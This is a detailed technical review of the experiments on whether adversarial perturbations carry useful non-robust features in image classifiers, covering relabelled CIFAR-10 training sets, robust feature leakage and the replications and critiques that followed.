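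A more serious concern is that such a search would let the correct labels influence the result, even though the network never trains on them. A network can fit the deterministic-target set by using the visible content, the perturbations or both, and the training settings may well affect the mixture. Whoever picks the settings with the highest clean accuracy therefore picks the network that relied most on the perturbations. If the settings were chosen this way, 43.7% is what a network can achieve with favourable settings, and an arbitrary choice might give much less. In a replication on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) obtained 62.0% for the random-target set but only 33.4% for the deterministic-target set, which would fit this explanation, though other differences in the set-up could also be responsible.

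The researchers could have avoided most of the problem by setting aside a few thousand clean, correctly labelled training images for choosing the settings, and using the test set only for the final measurement. Correct labels would still have guided the choice of settings, but the reported accuracy would not have been inflated by picking the settings that happened to score best on the test set.

### The check on CIFAR-10.1

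A reader in the same Reddit discussion wondered whether the features the new classifiers learn, being meaningless to people, carry over from the CIFAR-10 training set to this particular test set but not to new photographs. In response, andrew_ilyas ran the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, and the paper includes the results.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built this set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) to find out whether years of tuning on the same 10,000 test images had made published accuracies misleading. They collected about 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million small pictures from which CIFAR-10 came, using the same search keywords. To imitate the original procedure, one researcher picked candidates and another reviewed them. They removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new pictures until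 the set was complete.

All 30 classifiers in their study did worse on the new images. Ordinary ResNets, for example, fell from about 93% to 85%. The new accuracy followed the old one closely along a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.62 \times \text{original accuracy} - 65.51\%$$

Ilyas and colleagues compared their own results with this kind of line and noted that their classifiers did better than it predicts:

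| Training set | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Prediction from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-target | 63.3% | 55% | 37% |
| Deterministic-target | 43.7% | 44% | 5% |

The comparison with the line is worth very little, because almost any working classifier with these original scores would beat the line's predictions. The line comes from classifiers with original accuracies between about 80% and 97%, and it makes no sense far below that range. It predicts less than chance for the deterministic-target network, and a negative accuracy for any network that scores under 40% on the original test set. The updated line in the 2019 study by Recht and colleagues is steeper and predicts even lower accuracies for the two networks, 34% and 1%.

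Both networks' accuracies are far above the 10% that guessing would give, even with the 95% range of about two points either side that comes from using only 2,000 images. The random-target network loses about eight points, roughly as many as an ordinary ResNet. The deterministic-target network loses no measurable accuracy. This is odd because every classifier in the original study lost accuracy, and Ilyas and colleagues do not explain it.

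The loss of eight points might look like a sign of tuning on the old test set. To separate the possible causes of such losses, the 2019 study splits the difference between the error rates on the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the wider populations of images from which the two sets come. The first part, the adaptivity gap, is the effect of tuning on the old test images. The second is the effect of any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is sampling error in the new set. Recht and colleagues consider the first part an unlikely cause of the losses they found, because the most recent classifiers lost the least even though they had been through the most rounds of tuning on the old images,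 and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. They conclude that the new images are slightly harder, which is probably also why the random-target network does worse on them.

The CIFAR-10.1 test thus largely rules out luck in selection, because Ilyas ran it only after the reader's question. It doesn't rule out that the grid search favoured a certain kind of network. If correct labels helped to pick a network that relies on perturbations, that network would do well on the new images too. The test also doesn't show that the learned features are useful outside Tiny Images, the source of both test sets. Any regularity in how that collection gathered, shrank or compressed its pictures would probably appear in both. Ilyas told readers that the results don't show whether the features carry over to other datasets.

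### Accuracy during training

In the main table, Ilyas and colleagues report CIFAR-10 accuracy at the last step of training, not at the step where the network did best on the clean test set. This was the cautious choice, because picking the best step would have meant using the test set to select among many versions of the same network.

Accuracy at the last step could still be unrepresentative if it changed a lot late in training. This could happen on the deterministic-target set, where a network might first learn from the perturbations and later rely more and more on the visible content. Its training loss would keep falling while its accuracy on clean images got worse. On ordinary data, a network that fits its training set better usually also becomes more accurate on the test set, at least up to a point.

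The researchers plot accuracy on the clean test set during training for both ways of choosing the target. They mention a decline only for the sets made with an adversarially trained source classifier. If accuracy also peaked and then fell for the sets made with a standard classifier, the figures of 63.3% and 43.7% understate what the networks had learned at the peak, which would strengthen the case that the perturbations contain useful information.

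### Are the new classifiers robust?

Ilyas and colleagues do not report how the classifiers trained on the random-target and deterministic-target sets perform under attack, though they measured this for several other networks. The closest comparison is a network they trained on a different altered version of CIFAR-10. They made each image in that version by changing a random training picture until it produced nearly the same activity in the last internal layer of a standard network as a second picture did, then gave it the second picture's correct label. The network trained on these images classified 87.68% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.82% under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.25, and none with a budget of 0.5. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated that measurement with a similar result, and also reports only clean accuracy for the two relabelled sets.

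The classifiers in the main table are probably just as easy to fool. If they learned only non-robust features from the perturbations, an attacker with the same budget should be able to reverse everything they learned. Measuring their accuracy under attack would be a simple test of this explanation. If a network kept much of its 63.3% or 43.7% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.5, it must have learned some robust features from the relabelled images.

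## Why is the deterministic version the stronger test?

If the perturbations also pushed some robust features slightly towards the target class, a new classifier could score well on clean images without using non-robust features. The random-target set doesn't rule this out. In the deterministic-target set, robust features lead to wrong answers on clean images, so they can't explain a score above chance. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the deterministic-target set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-target set.

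### An example with two features

Suppose an image consists of two numbers and belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The first number is $r = y$ and the second is $n = 0.1y$, so either number reveals the class. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.2 can change $n$ from 0.1 to −0.1 or back, but would need a budget of 2 to reverse $r$. This makes $r$ a robust feature and $n$ a non-robust one. For simplicity, assume that a perturbation towards the target class $t$ sets $n$ to $0.1t$ and leaves $r$ unchanged.

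| True class | Label in training | $r$ | $n$ | Share of random-target set | Share of deterministic-target set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.1 | 25% | 0% |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | 25% | 50% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | 25% | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | 25% | 0% |

In the random-target set, $r$ agrees with the label half the time, which is no better than guessing, so only $n$ predicts the label. A learner that fits this set has to use $n$, and it will then classify every clean image correctly, because $n$ also agrees with the true class of clean images.

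In the deterministic-target set, $n$ and $r$ each predict the label perfectly, so a learner reaches 100% training accuracy whether it answers with the sign of $n$ or the opposite of the sign of $r$. But a clean image of class +1 has $r = +1$ and $n = +0.1$, so a learner that relied on $n$ correctly answers +1, while one that relied on $r$ answers −1. Clean accuracy therefore shows which feature the learner used, since it is 100% for $n$ and 0% for $r$.

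A good score on the deterministic-target set is far from automatic. Take a linear classifier whose two weights start at zero, and train it by gradient descent. In every training image $r = -t$ and $n = 0.1t$, so each step changes the weight of $r$ ten times as much as the weight of $n$. The weights end up in the proportion −1 to 0.1. For a clean image of class +1, the weighted sum is then proportional to

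$$(-1)(1) + (0.1)(0.1) = -0.99,$$

which gives the wrong answer. This learner gets every clean image wrong, although $n$ was available to it throughout. Trained on the random-target set, where the contributions of $r$ cancel out, it gets every clean image right. A high clean score on the deterministic-target set therefore requires two things: the non-robust features must carry real information about the class, and the network must give them enough weight to overcome the robust ones.

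### The conditions behind the two training sets

Ilyas and colleagues describe what each relabelled set should achieve as a condition on how features correlate with the new label. For two classes, with $t$ as the new label, the condition for the random-target set is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\left[\,t \cdot f(x)\,\right]\;\begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on natural images} \\ \approx 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

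The condition for the deterministic-target set is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deterministic}}\left[\,t \cdot f(x)\,\right]\;\begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on natural images} \\ < 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful on natural images} \\ \text{any value} & \text{if } f \text{ is not useful on natural images.}\end{cases}$$

The two-feature example meets both conditions. The average of $t \cdot n$ is 0.1 in each set, or 1 after rescaling $n$ to variance one. The average of $t \cdot r$ is 0 in the random-target set and −1 in the deterministic-target set. Features that are useless on natural images can take any value because learning them does not improve a network's accuracy on the clean test set.

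In the deterministic-target set, which has ten classes, a robust feature correlates negatively with its own class's label and positively with the next class's label. For example, a perfect detector of visible frogs would respond to exactly the images labelled "horse", so its correlation with that label is 1. Its correlation with the label "frog" is −1/9, because no image that shows a frog has that label.

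The relabelling algorithm only approximates these conditions. Nobody can list all the features of a natural image and check them one by one, so the researchers use trained networks to stand in for the two kinds of feature. The weak point is the "≈ 0" in the condition for the random-target set, because a small positive correlation would satisfy it and might be enough to train a fairly good classifier.

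### How a robust feature can leak into the labels

In the two-feature example, the perturbation did not change $r$. A real perturbation follows the gradient of the source classifier, which normally relies on robust features too, so the perturbation moves those features slightly towards the target. The budget is too small to reverse them, but the shift gives them a weak correlation with the new label, which is called robust feature leakage.

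Engstrom and colleagues illustrate it with a single feature $f$ that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a budget of 0.1. With random targets and no perturbation, the feature has no correlation with the label. After the attack, its values are as follows:

| Picture | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | −0.9 | −1.1 |

If "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average of feature times label rises from 0 to 0.1. A linear classifier trained with the usual loss will give the feature a small positive weight, about 0.2. It then assigns a clean picture of a cat only a 55% probability of being a cat, and it gets half of the training labels right. Its accuracy on clean pictures is still 100%, because accuracy depends only on which class is more probable, not by how much. A faint leak can therefore produce a high clean score even if the images contain no non-robust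 features.

With deterministic targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and has the value 0.9, while every dog is labelled "cat" and has the value −0.9. Leakage has moved the average of feature times label from −1 to −0.9, which is still strongly negative, so a network that learns this feature will get clean images wrong. For any budget $\varepsilon$ below 1, the average is $\varepsilon$ with random targets and $-(1-\varepsilon)$ with deterministic ones.

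Leakage would cast doubt only on the claim that the information a network learns from the perturbations lies in non-robust features. It would not make the perturbations meaningless quirks of the source classifier, because a robust feature is real information about the class. A network that learned one from leaked traces in the perturbations would still have learned something true about natural images.

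### Goh's test with ten linear features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much clean accuracy leakage can supply, using the CIFAR-10 versions of both relabelled sets. Goh started with a robust linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each class, and took these ten sums as features. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set using only those ten features.

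Ilyas and colleagues define robustness only for two classes, so Goh proposed two criteria for ten, and the features meet both. Under the first, a feature's correlation with at least one class must not turn negative under any perturbation of up to 0.25 in L2 distance. Under the second, the feature must come from a model whose prediction stays the same within that distance for at least 80% of test images. Because the features are linear, Goh could calculate the effect of the worst perturbation exactly instead of searching for it with PGD.

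On the clean test set, the classifier trained on the random-target set scored 23.5%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so that set does have leakage. The classifier trained on the deterministic-target set scored 6.81%, which is below 10% by far more than sampling error on 10,000 images could explain. Goh calls this negative leakage and concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy from training on the deterministic-target set.

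Goh gives the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the correct comparison is with 63.3%, the CIFAR-10 score of the new classifier trained on the random-target set. The 88% may come from the 87.9% in the same table, which is for Restricted ImageNet, or from the 87.68% that Ilyas and colleagues report for a different altered version of CIFAR-10. The error makes leakage look less important than it is. The ten features recover 13.5 of the classifier's 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter, whereas using 88% would make the share only 17%. Goh's comparison for the deterministic-target set, "out of 44%", is correct.

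Goh describes 23.5% as a weak lower bound. Ten weighted sums of pixel values capture very little of what a picture shows, and an adversarially trained deep network has many more robust features that could leak. But the figure measures how much accuracy the leaked features could provide, which may differ from how much the new ResNet-50 gained from them, since a network with better clues available might not have used them. Goh also tested robustness only up to a distance of 0.25, half the distance allowed when making the relabelled images. Some of the ten features may fail at 0.5, in which case part of the 23.5% comes from features that count as non-robust in the original experiment.

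In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that leakage is a valid concern and say it was one of the main reasons they created the deterministic-target set. They no longer rest the whole argument on the random-target set, which they say shows that PGD alters real features of the data and that networks can learn from labels that make no sense to people. They cite the deterministic-target set to support the claim that non-robust features are sufficient by themselves.

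### Later tests of leakage

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated Goh's procedure with features from deep networks. They studied universal perturbations, single patterns that each push many images towards the same target class. Their images came from ten equal-sized groups of ImageNet classes, and they chose the target classes at random. A network trained from scratch on these images scored 26.5% on the clean test set, where guessing gives 10%.

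They then took the last internal layer of several networks trained in advance, kept it fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on top:

| Source of the fixed features | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 36.9% |
| Standard network with different starting parameters | 35.0% |
| Standard network of a different design | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

The robust features reach 22.3% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for the network trained from scratch. They recover 12.3 of the 16.5 points by which that network beats guessing, or about three quarters, a much larger share than Goh found with linear features. Park and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs but can't account for the whole signal. The gap between the two accuracies is weak support for this by itself, because the fixed features come from networks that had already learned from correct labels, an advantage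 the network trained from scratch did not have.

The deterministic version, which shifts the labels by one class, is better evidence because robust features should push a new network's score below 10%. The network still scored up to 19.1%, so something in the perturbations must have raised its score.

Park and colleagues also tested stronger perturbations. If a universal perturbation worked by moving robust features a little, scaling it up should move them a lot, and an adversarially trained network should eventually respond. They computed a perturbation towards "bird" on a standard network and scaled it up. Standard networks, including one not used to compute the perturbation, predicted "bird" more and more often. The adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength, though it did respond to a perturbation computed on a robust network.

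These results apply to universal perturbations, which carry much less usable information than perturbations computed separately for each image. Neither Goh nor Park and colleagues tested the original CIFAR-10 sets with deep robust features, so it is unknown how much of the 63.3% could come from leakage. The share could be well above Goh's estimate.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, used deterministic targets to control for leakage in a study of how the two kinds of feature are related. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-50 scored 46.8% after training with random targets and 21.9% with deterministic ones. The deterministic score is half of what Ilyas and colleagues obtained and is also below the 33.4% in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. All three deterministic scores are above 10%, which is enough to support the argument, but the size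 of the effect clearly depends on details of the set-up.

Springer and colleagues then tested the same networks on images designed to contain only robust features. They made each one by altering a randomly chosen test picture until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to a second picture, then gave it the second picture's label. If robust and non-robust features came from separate patterns, the network trained with deterministic targets should have scored below 10% on these images. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on how robust the network used to make the images was. They infer that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

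The margin over chance is small and may have another explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that training sets made by a similar method still contain non-robust features. A network trained on one of these sets was about as vulnerable to attacks on predictive features as an ordinary network. Springer and colleagues' test images may also have contained non-robust features, which would raise the score without any link between the two kinds of features.

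### Shifted labels: which features did the network prefer?

For a network trained on the deterministic-target set, the two kinds of feature in a clean test image conflict. The visible content points to the next class, because the training images were labelled that way, while the non-robust features point to the true class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore scored the CIFAR-10 network's predictions against both classes. The network predicted the true class for 43.7% of the images, the next class for 16.2%, and one of the other eight classes for the remaining 40.1%.

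The network scored 43.7%, so it can't have learned only from visible content, which would have left it close to zero. Leakage can't explain the score either, because leaked robust features are still associated with the wrong class in this set.

The network is very unlikely to have ignored visible content altogether, because it put 16.2% of the images in the next class. If it had ignored that content, nothing would have made its errors favour the next class. Spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the errors would put about 6.3% of the images in each. An even spread is only a rough guide, since some classes look more alike than others, but 16.2% is more than two and a half times that share.

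So the network learned both associations and followed the non-robust one more often. Engstrom and colleagues used this comparison to answer Nakkiran, who had reported his own shifted-label scores and suggested that PGD might only leak a small amount of non-robust features into the images. They argued that if the leak were that small, the network would have relied mostly on the visible content.

This comparison measures the preference only roughly. PGD altered each training image until it was confidently classified as its target class, so the non-robust features in training may have been stronger than in any natural photograph. If those features are too weak in some clean images, a network that relied on them almost entirely in training could classify those images by their visible content instead. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives two general reasons why such networks fall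 short of full accuracy: the perturbed training images differ from natural ones, and the perturbations may not use a wide enough variety of features.

### Images made with an adversarially trained source classifier

The most direct control changes only the source classifier. Ilyas and colleagues made both CIFAR-10 training sets again, this time computing the perturbations from an adversarially trained network. The budget of 0.5 is the one that this network had learned to withstand, so PGD mostly failed to change its answer. The new images should therefore contain few non-robust features that predict the target class. Here are the scores of the new classifiers, next to the original ones:

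| Source classifier | Random-target set, true labels | Deterministic-target set, true labels | Deterministic-target set, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial training | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The fall from 43.7% to 5.8% rules out explanations unrelated to the content of the perturbations. Both versions use the same photographs, wrong labels and clean test set. If a labelling or scoring mistake had produced the 43.7%, or if any small change to the images could produce it, the robust source classifier should have given a similar result.

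The 65.5% accuracy on shifted labels rules out another objection, that the new networks couldn't learn the shifted classes from visible content. They learned them quite well once the perturbations were no longer more useful for predicting the label. So in the original experiment, the network could have learned from visible content but still used the perturbations more.

Even so, 65.5% is well below the roughly 95% that the new classifier should score on shifted labels if the perturbations had no effect. In that case, it would simply learn the ten classes from their visible content under different names. This gap suggests that perturbations from the robust source classifier still interfered with learning, which is plausible because adversarial training had not made the source classifier fully robust at this perturbation budget.

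With random targets, the robust source classifier gives 25.2%, more than twice chance. This probably comes from leakage, because the visible content is unrelated to the labels and an attack on a robust network mainly pushes its robust features as far towards the target as the budget allows. Goh obtained a similar score, 23.5%, by a very different method. A score above 10% on a random-target set is therefore not necessarily evidence for non-robust features. The 25.2% also makes it less likely that leakage alone produced the 63.3%, though it sets no strict limit, because perturbations from a standard source classifier might leak different robust features.

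The cat-and-dog example suggests a possible reason clean accuracy declined during training on the images from the robust source classifier. A simple classifier treats all values above zero as "cat" and does well on clean pictures. A flexible network can eventually fit the training labels exactly by learning that 1.1 means "cat" and 0.9 means "dog". This distinction doesn't help with a clean picture of a cat, which has a value of exactly 1. The networks may have learned something similar as they fitted the relabelled images more closely.

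### Contaminated features

Leakage concerns robust features that a perturbation moves slightly. Goh's other objection is to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature itself.

Goh first looked for useful, non-robust features in linear models that tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He split the images into their independent directions of variation and measured how useful and how robust each was. The fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single direction was clearly useful but non-robust. He then constructed useful, non-robust features in two ways.

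One way is to add up many fragile features that are each almost useless. If $k$ uncorrelated features each have a correlation of $u$ with the label, their rescaled sum has a correlation of about $u\sqrt{k}$. For 400 features with a correlation of 0.03 each, that is 0.6. Goh considers this closest to what the MIT group had in mind. Each feature carries a little real information about the label, and a perturbation that reverses the features also reverses that information.

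The other way is the mixture described earlier, of a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, which Goh calls contamination. Suppose again that $r = y$, but that the second number in the image is now $q$, which is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, whatever the class. A source classifier computes

$$c = r + 50q.$$

On natural images, $c$ is $y + 0.5$ or $y - 0.5$, so its sign is always right. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can change $q$ by almost 0.2 and therefore $c$ by about 10, which easily reverses the sign. So $c$ is useful and non-robust by the definition. But the part that the attacker changes is pure noise, as in World 1, where perturbations exploit quirks of the model.

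If the source classifier relied only on features like $c$, a new classifier trained on the deterministic-target set should do no better than guessing on clean images. In this set, an image of class +1 receives the label −1, keeps $r$ at about +1, and now has $q$ at about −0.2. A new classifier can learn the label from the opposite of $r$ or from the sign of $q$. On clean images, the opposite of $r$ is always wrong and the sign of $q$ is right half the time. A weighted sum of the two can do better only if it gives $r$ a positive weight, as $c$ does. But every training image pushes that weight down, so a linear classifier that starts from zero, as in the first example, gets every clean image wrong. The new CIFAR-10 classifier scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, which is strong evidence that the source classifier also used fragile features that are informative in themselves.

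The random-target set could not have settled this, because the attack on $c$ in that set also moves $r$ by about 0.004 towards the target. A new classifier that picks up this trace of $r$ could do well on clean images even though the only fragile part of the feature is noise.

Goh acknowledged that the deterministic version separates the two constructions and found this surprising, because no simple definition had separated them. The result doesn't rule out contaminated features. A network could have many of them alongside informative fragile features, and the deterministic-target set would still produce a score above chance.

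A more recent theory also involves mixed features. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions for, so changing one feature disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that this interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, though vulnerability can also have other causes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest without testing it that the relabelled images work because their perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. For that to explain the 43.7% accuracy, the interfering features must be informative about natural images, because training on noise like $q$ should not lift the new classifier above chance.

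## Does it work with other perturbations, networks and data?

### Perturbations that fool only one network

The effect disappears for some adversarial perturbations. Nakkiran made perturbations that reliably fool one network but hardly affect any other. A new classifier trained on images with these perturbations does worse than guessing on clean test images.

He reasoned that the gradient PGD follows has two parts. One part changes real features of the target class, such as the blueness of planes, and other networks respond to those features too. The other part is peculiar to the network under attack. To keep only the peculiar part, Nakkiran trained eleven ResNet-18s (a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with 18 layers) on CIFAR-10 from different random starting parameters. He attacked one of them, $f$, and used the other ten, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, to hold the attack in check. For an image of class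 $y$ and a target class $t$, the attack looks within the budget for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term is small when the attacked network predicts the target class, and PGD normally uses only this term. The second is small when the other ten networks still predict the true class.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose each network's score for the target class is the sum of a feature that all the networks share and a quirk of its own. With budget $\varepsilon$, PGD raises the shared feature and the attacked network's quirk by about $0.71\varepsilon$ each. The attacked network's score rises by $1.41\varepsilon$, and any other network's score rises by $0.71\varepsilon$ because of the shared feature. In Nakkiran's attack, the second term pushes the shared feature down as hard as the first pushes it up,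 so nearly the whole budget goes into the quirk. The attacked network's score still rises by $0.95\varepsilon$, but the score of a network outside the group of eleven doesn't change.

Nakkiran ran both attacks under two kinds of limit. One was the L2 distance. The other, called L-infinity, caps the change to each pixel value separately. He counted an attack as transferring if another, freshly trained ResNet-18 also answered with the target class. He then made a deterministic-target set with each attack and trained a new classifier on it:

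| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers | New classifier, true labels | New classifier, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks fool the original network almost every time, but the new classifiers learn very different things. After training on Nakkiran's L2 perturbations, a classifier assigns 70.8% of clean images to the next class, so it has mostly learned to label dogs as "frogs". This is similar to the 5.8% and 65.5% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with an adversarially trained source classifier.

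The low scores don't quite prove that these perturbations are free of useful features. The second term also rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident of the true class, so the attack may add non-robust dog features to a picture of a dog. In the deterministic-target set, those features would be labelled "frog", like the visible dog, and would lower the score on clean images. Random targets would avoid this, because the dog features would appear equally often under every label, but Nakkiran reports only deterministic targets.

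His results for ordinary PGD are also weaker than the original ones, which were 43.7% on true labels and 16.2% on shifted labels. He used a smaller network, 10 PGD steps instead of 100, and an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the original. Spread evenly, that budget changes each pixel value by about 11.5 brightness levels, compared with 2.3 in the original. The larger perturbations evidently did not make up for the other differences, and may have hurt the results if the new classifier learned to rely on stronger patterns than clean photographs contain.

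Under the L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels, the classifier trained on PGD images followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. The MIT group had expected this only if PGD leaked very few non-robust features into the images. The classifier still scored 23.7% on true labels, well above chance, so it learned something useful from the perturbations, though less than the MIT result would suggest.

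Nakkiran also showed that a network can acquire quirks when the data contain no fragile signal. He generated all-black and all-white images with a little random noise in each pixel, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values centred on −1 for black and +1 for white, a simple linear rule separates the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

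The MIT group accepted both demonstrations in a reply printed with Nakkiran's comment. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Nakkiran pointed out that the original result could also be used to corrupt training data. Suppose someone perturbs every CIFAR-10 image towards the next class but keeps the correct labels. Anyone who inspected this training set would see ordinary pictures with correct labels. But it is the deterministic-target set with the labels renamed, so that "frog" becomes "dog" and "dog" becomes "deer". A network trained on it should give the same answers as before under the new names. It would assign 43.7% of clean test images to the previous class, calling dogs "deer" and cats "birds", and would classify only 16.2% correctly.

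### Network designs and transfer

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by shared features. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features fools both. If this is right, a network design that is easy to fool with perturbations from a ResNet-50 should also learn a lot from images relabelled with a ResNet-50.

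They tested this prediction with five network designs. They trained each design on the deterministic-target set and measured its accuracy on clean test images. They also measured how often perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 fooled networks of the same designs with standard training. The designs that were easier to fool also scored higher after training on the relabelled images. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison counting only cases where the fooled network answered with the target class, and found the same pattern.

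The comparison covers only five designs, and they differ in many ways besides the features they learn. A design that resembles the ResNet-50 could be easier to fool because it develops similar quirks. But similar quirks would not raise accuracy on clean photographs, so they can't explain that part of the pattern.

Nakkiran's experiment is better evidence for the link because he deliberately varied the transfer rate while keeping the network design the same. In his four tests, transfer rates of 82.5%, 52.1%, 1.7% and 0.8% corresponded to clean accuracies of 33.2%, 23.7%, 2.8% and 2.5%. The MIT group added his non-transferring set to their own plot and reported that it fitted the trend line of the five designs. The transfer rate therefore seems to predict well whether perturbations will work for training, at least among networks that learn from labelled images.

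### Repetitions on CIFAR-10

Several groups have repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with PGD and an L2 budget:

| Source | Random targets | Deterministic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Nakkiran | not reported | 33.2% |
| Springer and colleagues | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Park and colleagues | 64.3% | not reported |
| Kumano and colleagues | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | 62.0% | 33.4% |

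All of these scores are at least twice what guessing would give, so the effect is clearly real. Its size varies a lot, however, and the deterministic scores differ by a factor of two.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) reports the highest random-target score. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used a WideResNet, which has fewer but much wider layers than a ResNet-50, and an L2 attack with the same settings as the original (a budget of 0.5 and 100 steps of length 0.1). The deterministic score of 42.8% is almost the same as the original 43.7%, so the original result did not depend on one network design or one group's code.

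Kumano and colleagues drew their random targets from the nine wrong classes, whereas Ilyas and colleagues drew from all ten and so left about a tenth of the images, roughly 5,000, with their correct labels. Kumano and colleagues still reached 77.1% without any correct labels, which suggests that those labels were not responsible for the original 63.3%.

Park and colleagues used ResNet-18s and a budget of 1.0. They say they tried a grid of training settings and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which will have raised their figure a little. They found that networks overfitted the altered images without data augmentation, but in the original grid search, three of the four best settings had no augmentation. Nobody has explained this disagreement, which could account for some of the spread in the table.

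### Other limits and simpler pictures

Kumano and colleagues also tried two other collections of small grey pictures, each with ten classes: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains items of clothing. They perturbed the images under three kinds of limit. Besides the L2 and L-infinity limits, they used one that restricts only the number of pixels that may change. The attack picks the pixel with the steepest gradient, then the next, and may change each chosen pixel by any amount. The budgets were:

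| Limit | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity (change to each value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Number of pixels | 10 | 35 | 150 |

For the two simpler collections they trained a convolutional network with six layers. The new classifiers scored as follows on clean test images:

| Limit and target rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
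| L2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| L2, next class | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| L-infinity, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| L-infinity, next class | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Few pixels, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Few pixels, next class | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), by the same researchers, gives a much shorter summary. It cites accuracies of 92% for MNIST, 54% for Fashion-MNIST and 77% for CIFAR-10 as evidence that perturbations contain features of the target class. These are the L2 results for random wrong targets, with the decimals dropped. This is the easier version of the experiment, because leaked robust features can help the new classifier. With deterministic targets, the accuracies are 38.4%, 25.1% and 42.8%.

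The budgets also make the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results less convincing. Images in these datasets have only 784 pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 2.0 allows an average change of 0.07 per pixel value, or about 18 brightness levels, which is eight times the average for CIFAR-10. Such changes may well be visible on a plain black background, and they can shift robust features further. Even so, the deterministic L2 scores are above chance, which leakage alone would not explain.

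CIFAR-10 gives the clearest result under the L-infinity limit. The deterministic score of 51.5% is higher than the original L2 score and more than twice the 23.7% Nakkiran got under the same kind of limit. So limiting the change to each pixel does not always give a weak result. Kumano and colleagues allowed changes about three times as large as Nakkiran did, took 100 steps instead of 10, and used a bigger network. It is unclear which of these made the difference.

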